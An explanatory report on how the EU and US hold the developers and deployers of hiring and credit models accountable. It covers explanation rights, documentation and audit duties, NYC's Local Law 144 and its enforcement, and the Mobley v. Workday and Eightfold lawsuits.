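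BEUC supports its case with legal argument and gives no figures on how many consumers ask for an explanation or get a decision changed as a result. CK's experience suggests that the right can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then declined to act, although the company had given her no further information. When the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years later, the court in Vienna still had to decide what she should receive. Few people would persist this long over a €10 phone contract, though others may get an answer sooner because cases that reach the highest court are unusually hard-fought.

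BEUC therefore wants deployers to give explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse a request. This would help people who do not know they can ask, and spare them from justifying their motives. In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that a company may refuse an access request made only to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. An applicant who wants to understand and contest a refusal has a different purpose, but a company might now dispute this. The right could also change again, because the EU is still negotiating amendments to the GDPR and expects agreement in the first half of 2027, according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

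## What must developers do, and who checks?

Someone whose application is refused cannot see how the model treats other people. The companies that built and use the model hold the records that could show this. Outsiders can check the model only if the developer kept good records and someone has the right to demand them.

### The developer's work, step by step

Suppose a company builds a model that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs from their CVs, and sells it to employers.

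The company first writes down what its model is for and what employers must not use it for. This model helps employers choose whom to interview for call-centre jobs. It is unsuitable for promotions, dismissals or other kinds of job, because the company has no past cases of those. If the statement is dated before testing began, an inspector can compare it with sales contracts and usage logs to see whether the company later widened the purpose to please a customer.

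Next the company examines its data and labels. Its label is "still employed after six months and rated good by a supervisor", so it has to ask whether supervisors rate some groups too harshly. It should record where the past cases came from, who is missing from them, how each employer recorded the label and the results of re-checking a sample. An outsider can then re-check another sample.

The company then tests the model on each group separately, using applicant records it did not use in training. It should keep the counts for each group, because an auditor cannot recover them from a ratio. It should also keep the results of failed tests, since a pass after 20 attempts may be luck.

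All this documentation must include the model's version number. If the company retrains its model every three months, a test of the January version is weak evidence about the version that ranked someone in October.

Employers need instructions that their recruiters can follow. These should explain the score and its error rates, which kinds of applicant the company never tested the model on, and when to disregard the score. An inspector can read the instructions and then ask the recruiters what they actually do.

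The employer and the company must work together to monitor for gaps between groups, because the employer has the applicants and the company has the model. The employer should log each score with its date, inputs and model version, and regularly send the company results by group. An auditor with that log can rerun old cases and check whether the scores match.

When someone finds a fault, the company has to correct the model or withdraw it. The record should show when the fault came to light, who decided what to do, which employers the company told, and whether those employers reconsidered applicants the faulty version had ranked too low. A company could easily repair its model but skip that last step. Old documents need correcting too, as Amsterdam's outdated register entry for Smart Check shows.

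### Datasheets and model cards

A datasheet accompanies a dataset and records who collected the data and why, what each row represents, where the labels came from, who is missing and which uses would be inappropriate. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended and excluded uses, its training data, its test results by group and its known limitations. For the call-centre model, the datasheet would record that the past cases include only people whom employers hired. The model card would show how often the model ranks good applicants from each group too low.

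Most evidence on how completely developers fill in these documents comes from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. In July 2022 it held 55,280 models and 6,758 datasets, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). Only 40% of the models and 28% of the datasets had a card with anything in it.

Developers document popular datasets and models better. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 dataset cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,111 model cards, found that most models with many downloads had a card, though some cards were much more informative than others. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular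 models that had little or no documentation. Downloads tended to rise afterwards, which gives developers a modest incentive to write good cards.

Model cards often cover technical details better than the information auditors need. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a sample of 100 model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability.

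These figures describe openly shared models. A bank's credit model usually has no public card, so the figures may not show how well banks document their models internally. A complete card can also be wrong, because developers write it themselves and counting its sections does not test what they contain.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act makes most of these steps legal duties for high-risk systems, and most of them fall on the provider, or developer. The provider must manage risks, meet the data standards in Article 10, prepare technical documentation and instructions, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. It must also monitor the system after the sale, and correct or withdraw it if it doesn't comply with the Act.

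The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider. Public bodies and lenders that score individuals' credit must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

Providers of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance before the sale. Of the uses on the Act's list, outside certifiers ("notified bodies") currently assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition, according to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026.

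A deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations, set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

An employer that sets up a general-purpose language model to rank job applicants would probably fall under the last of these. It would then have to test and document the system as if it had built it. The original developer must normally help by providing technical documentation, describing known limitations and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores this restriction could have to meet all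 the provider's duties without much of the information it needs to do so.

Retraining is harder to classify. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A bank that retrains a purchased credit model on its own customers' data might therefore become the provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this question in June 2026.

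### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them to 2 December 2027, and delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the change, partly because the European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

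According to the recitals to the amending regulation, the delay happened because technical standards were behind schedule and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The Act sets duties in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to work out the technical details. If a developer follows an official "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that the developer meets the duties the standard covers.

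The Commission originally proposed to apply the rules only when standards and guidance were available. As CERRE explains, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring by 2 September 2027, which could leave developers only three months to use it before the rules apply.

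Without standards, each developer would have had to guess which tests were sufficient, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed. A small company could have paid for one assessment in 2026 and another when the standard appeared. This is a good reason to postpone duties that depend on technical detail, such as how to measure accuracy, but a weaker reason to postpone the others, since developers can state a model's purpose, count its errors by group or keep a log without a standard.

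The delay also leaves applicants without these protections for longer, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. The exemption for systems already on the market could extend this gap well beyond 2027, because a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model to new customers. This gives developers a reason to launch early and, because a significant design change ends the exemption, to avoid major improvements later.

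Some critics object to the delay because they think the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU merely bought itself time, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

### Internal, paid and official audits

| Type of audit | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Potentially everything, including code, data and failed tests | Low, because managers can limit the audit and withhold the results |
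| Paid outside firm | What the client and its software supplier agree to share | Partial, because the client chooses and pays the auditor |
| Public authority | What the law lets it demand | High in relation to the company, but dependent on funding and political support |

Internal auditors are best placed to find a fault before release, but the public has little reason to rely on their word alone. Paying an outside firm does not fully solve this problem. *Null Compliance* (2024) cites air-quality research which found that both regulated firms and third-party auditors produced false data.

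An authority can be more independent, but it needs legal powers and expert staff. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce equality law can request a system's documentation through the national authority that supervises the system. Where necessary, that authority must obtain the documentation from the provider or deployer. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and preserve data, but only for systems it supervises. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority would normally supervise a CV-ranking tool built on another company's model.

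Audits also differ in what they examine. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, proposes checking a system against criteria set in advance. Its criteria for hiring tools cover governance and risk assessment as well as differences in selection rates. An auditor who looks only at selection rates could pass a tool that nobody is responsible for fixing.

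### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that the tool is in use.

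The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of the group with scores above the median if it scores them. Each group's rate is then divided by the highest group's rate to give its "impact ratio". The law does not set a minimum ratio or require an employer to correct a disparity.

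Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for documents from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 had published both. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits and included only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

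These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and two employers with the same software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or was exempt.

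The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that employers also publish mainly favourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, the four-fifths guideline. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer that publishes a bad result risks a discrimination claim, whereas hiding it risks a city fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

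### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues found that missing information about applicants' sex or race could hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 do not state their sex. Among the other 600, the tool advances 150 of 300 men and 129 of 300 women, an impact ratio of 0.86. If the 400 are 200 men and 200 women, and the tool advances 100 of the men but only 60 of the women, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is 0.76.

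Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of women to men of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

Auditors often leave out small groups. City rules let them omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they omitted a fifth of the impact ratios in the reports in *Null Compliance* for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. This avoids unreliable figures but leaves those applicants with no information. Auditors could pool several years of data instead.

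Auditors may also be unable to examine the model or its training data, because most employers lease their tools and the law places no duties on the software suppliers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone could miss recruiters who disregard its scores for one group more often than for another.

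Past results can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that companies often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one. They had to drop one report from their data because its owner removed it before they had saved a proper copy. As far as they know, the city keeps no public archive of the audits.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

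The comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found only one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department received only two complaints in the whole period, according to GLACIS, a compliance vendor. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, only a quarter reached the right department. The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law, because applicants may not know that a tool ranked them, and those who do may not manage to complain.

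Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement. That forecast covers all the department's work, and law firms have a commercial interest in warning clients about enforcement. Repeating the comptroller's review of the same 32 companies would be a better test of whether the department has improved.

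Employers can still dispute whether the law covers them. The accounting firm PwC published the results of its *Independent bias audit* (2026), completed in May, while reserving the right to argue that its tool falls outside the law.

Changes in federal policy could also affect the city's law. Employers worry about publishing a poor impact ratio partly because federal regulators might act on it, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has been retreating from such cases. Employers may therefore feel safer publishing bad results, but they may also have less reason to correct them. The city's rules take their race and sex categories from a federal workforce report that the commission has proposed to abolish. If the commission abolishes it, the city may have to write its own list.

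## Who is liable when a model's output does harm?

A rejected applicant who finds a poor impact ratio in an employer's published audit still has to work out whom to hold responsible. Legal liability concerns who must pay or change their conduct rather than who deserves moral blame, and a court can impose it on a company that meant no harm.

### Many contributors and no culprit

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a call-centre job, and the employer's ranking software places her 340th out of 400. Years earlier, supervisors at other firms had given older staff unfairly low ratings. A developer trained the software's model on those ratings, a manager at the employer switched on the ranking to save time, and a recruiter interviewed only the top 20. All of them contributed to her rejection, though none meant to reject anyone for being old.

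People usually blame someone only if that person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have acted differently. Here each person knew only some of the facts. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" for harm done by learning machines whose makers could not predict their behaviour. The gap is narrower for a ranking model than the phrase suggests, because the developer could easily have foreseen that supervisors' ratings might be unfair to older staff, even though no developer could have foreseen that this woman would be ranked 340th.

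People often blame the recruiter, who made the last decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A recruiter with 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and cannot see the training data. The Dutch caseworkers who reviewed benefit claims had a similarly limited view. The recruiter is still to blame for ignoring problems that could be noticed in 72 seconds, such as a low-ranked CV that plainly meets every requirement.

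A contributor to a harm is no less responsible because others contributed too. If the developer and the employer each skipped a test that would have caught the fault, either could have prevented the harm, so neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

### Foresight, control and benefit

The developer is often better able than its customers to foresee and prevent harm, which is a reason to hold it liable. Suppose a ranking tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 20% of those over 55. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an employer needs about 290 applicants in each age group. An employer that receives 60 applications a year from people over 55 would need nearly five years to collect that many. A developer with 200 such customers could do so in nine days, provided the customers shared their results. The developer can also correct the model for all its customers at once.

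But the employer knows things the developer does not, such as what the job involves and who applies for it. The employer also picks the cut-off and decides whether recruiters may overrule the score. If the developer warns that the tool is unsuitable for promotions and the employer uses it for them anyway, most of the blame belongs to the employer.

Both companies profit from the tool, while the rejected applicant gains little from a faster rejection. That is a reason for the companies to pay for the tool's mistakes even when neither was careless, but it doesn't determine how much each should pay.

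It would be better to let the injured person claim the full amount from either the employer or the developer, and leave the two to divide it afterwards, than to make only one of them liable. Small firms would pay for faults they cannot find if employers alone were liable, and employers would have little reason to heed the developer's warnings if liability fell only on the developer. The main drawback of shared liability is that the richer company may end up paying for the other's mistake. A developer can also undo the division with standard terms that oblige every customer to reimburse it, which returns the cost to the company less able to correct the model.

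### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a leading American case on whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination in hiring. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far have decided which claims may proceed, what evidence the parties must exchange and whom the plaintiffs may invite to join.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he says, had the same requirements as the contract work he was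 already doing there. He also alleges that Workday trained its tools on biased data, and that some employers required personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse.

Mobley sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), the complaint left unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory".

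How strong a hundred rejections are as evidence depends on how often qualified applicants normally pass screening. If they pass 10% of the time, 100 rejections in a row would almost never happen by chance. If they pass 2% of the time, about 13% of those who made 100 applications would be rejected every time, assuming the decisions were independent.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

American laws on job discrimination apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Mobley argued that the laws still covered Workday as an employment agency, an "indirect employer" or the employers' agent. Workforce Bulletin reports that the EEOC called Workday an employment agency in a brief supporting him.

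Judge Lin rejected the employment-agency theory in July 2024, because an employment agency finds candidates and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted the agent theory, so she did not need to decide the third. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview, whether the company uses people or software to do it.

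Her order distinguishes such tools from ordinary software. If an employer sorts its staff by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the employer alone decided whom to remove. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, the judge asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. So without the agent theory, apparently nobody would be liable. This is a persuasive reason for vendor liability, but the example involves deliberate discrimination, and Mobley's surviving claims don't depend on intent. The judge dismissed his intentional discrimination claim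 because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The court therefore decided that a vendor can be an agent, but did not decide whether Workday was one.

### What the applicants have to prove

The surviving federal claims rely on disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. The burden of proof shifts between the two sides, and the later steps depend on which protected attribute is at issue.

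| Step | Who must prove it | Race or sex (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act) | Age (Age Discrimination in Employment Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant | A specific practice causes a significant disparity | The same |
| 2 | Employer | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
| 3 | Applicant | An alternative would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it | No equivalent step |

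Suppose a hiring tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, and the employer proves that people with high scores do the job better. The applicants then produce a retrained version that predicts performance equally well but passes 48% of men and 40% of women. If the employer refuses to switch, it can lose the case. If the groups were instead younger and older applicants, the employer could win before the retrained version was considered, by showing that its choice was reasonable.

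The third step is hard for applicants, who seldom have the model or data they would need to find such an alternative. Defending a tool is also hard for its vendor, because a tool that predicts performance well in one job may predict it badly in another, and Workday's customers use its tools to fill thousands of kinds of job.

### The collective action over age

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under the order, an applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed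 the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The judge wrote that someone with a "low" score could qualify, but told the parties to agree on a cutoff.

Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, that employers choose whether to switch on the AI features, and that applicants differ too much in qualifications for one case to cover them all. It also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Every member's claim would depend on the same central question, whether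 the AI disadvantages older applicants. An applicant who wants a court to stop the practice does not have to show that they would have got the job, only that they had to compete on unequal terms. Claims for money might require examining each person separately.

The standard at this stage is low, and the only direct consequence was that Mobley could notify people. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2025 the judge added applicants scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and that in December the judge approved a plan for the notices.

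### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age discrimination law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree, one covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and the other Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Their decisions do not bind a court in California, and HR Dive reports that Judge Lin ruled for the applicants. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* dates the order to 6 March and describes its effect as "not much, carry on". The age claim depends on this ruling, which a higher court could still reverse. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early because, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), an appeal would not bring the case closer to its end.

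A ruling in May made the applicants' task harder by allowing Workday to withhold its bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the data fall under attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers curated them. Workday says that it rigorously tests its products and that they assess only job qualifications (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The applicants cannot check the claim about testing against the privileged data, but a company generally cannot rely on privileged results in court while refusing to disclose them. The ruling gives other developers a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, which would leave outsiders with less to examine.

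On 22 June, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that the Act does not protect out-of-state residents applying for out-of-state jobs. Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the judge found it enough that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under the Act, an agent is liable for its own conduct, so the applicants do not first have to show that a particular employer broke the law.

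The same order allowed one plaintiff to proceed with a claim that hiring tools can use employment gaps for medical leave as a proxy for disability. It removed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. These removals were procedural and did not decide whether the tools are fair.

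In January the judge said that evidence suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By September they were seeking a class action, Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. A class normally includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out, whereas the age collective includes only people who opt in.

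### Workday's defence

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday over age discrimination. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse the wider classes, which allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. The disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer configures them separately.

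Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined. Many employers use Workday only to collect applications. The objection is serious because the court's definition of the collective excludes anyone the AI did not score.

Another of Workday's arguments, that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, is weaker. The expert had no ages to analyse in the data the plaintiffs obtained. This leaves a gap in their evidence but does not show that the tools treat older people fairly, and the judge suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age.

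Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail with or without AI. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 3%, almost everyone would still report rejection or silence. An analyst would need about 1,500 applications to each set of employers to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

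The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday persuades the court to break up the collective, the members will have to pursue their age claims separately. A $500,000 expert analysis costs about $33 each when split among 15,000 people, but few rejected applicants could pay for one alone.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

A second case does not depend on proving discrimination. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued Eightfold, which also sells hiring software, in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold compiles information about applicants, some of it from outside their applications, and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each applicant matches a job. They argue that these scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers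 provide.

If the plaintiffs are right, the law treats Eightfold much like a company that runs background checks. An employer would have to tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to investigate any information an applicant disputed. For wilful violations, each person could claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss.

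The main question in the dispute is whether Eightfold assembles reports for employers or only supplies software that employers use to analyse their own records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a broad view of what counts as a report in a 2024 circular on worker scores, but withdrew the circular in May 2025.

The plaintiffs suing Eightfold don't need statistics on race or age, so they avoid the hardest part of Mobley's case. But if they win, Eightfold could comply by sending notices and correcting files, and a score based on an accurate file can still be biased.

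### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact liability in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing it as far as possible. The EEOC, which had backed Mobley a year earlier, then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and issued an opinion that such liability under Title VII is unconstitutional.

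An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Office's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind judges. Applicants can still sue once they have filed a complaint with the EEOC and it has closed the file. But they lose an investigator with legal powers and a budget, which matters most when the evidence is inside a vendor's systems.

Courts may yet agree with the Office that the law pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar doubt in 2009. The argument applies less easily to the age claim against Workday, because the Constitution restricts age-based decisions far less than race-based ones.

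### What the states can do

State discrimination laws apply regardless of federal enforcement. Under California rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, a company that uses an automated system to screen applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. This is close to Judge Lin's reading of federal law. The rules also require employers to keep the system's data for four years, and make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. Unlike the privilege ruling in Workday's case, the testing provision gives developers a reason to test openly.

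California's privacy regulator has separate rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or health care. From 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people before using it, explain how it works on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Individuals cannot sue under these rules and depend on the state to enforce them. An employer can try to avoid the rules by giving a recruiter real influence over each decision.

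An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Under such a rule, the applicant still has to prove the discrimination.

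Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, divided responsibility more explicitly by requiring both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. The legislature postponed the Act in August 2025, before its duties took effect, and its sponsors and critics continued to debate a narrower version. The 2024 text is therefore a useful model of shared liability, but not a reliable guide to what a rejected applicant in Colorado can claim.

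### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces. A developer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software.

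The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. Its recitals state that discrimination, privacy infringements and purely economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability.

| Harm from a defective model | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A hospital's model ranks a patient too low, and the delay causes lasting injury | Yes |
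| A ranking tool costs an older applicant a job | No |
| A lender's model wrongly refuses a loan | No |
| A fraud model wrongly flags a parent, who develops a diagnosed depression | Possibly, if the parent can prove that the defect caused it |

The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. To make this easier, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help many rejected applicants, but the directive doesn't cover their loss.

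The proposed AI Liability Directive might have filled part of that gap. The European Commission's 2022 draft would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. It covered any harm for which national law allows compensation, which can include discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

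Victims of discrimination in the EU therefore rely mainly on older laws. Under the equality directives, if a job applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under those directives to learn whom the employer hired, but that a complete refusal to provide information can count as evidence against the employer. The GDPR also allows claims for financial loss and distress caused by unlawful processing of personal data. If a developer and a deployer are both responsible for the same unlawful processing, the person harmed can claim the full amount from either one.
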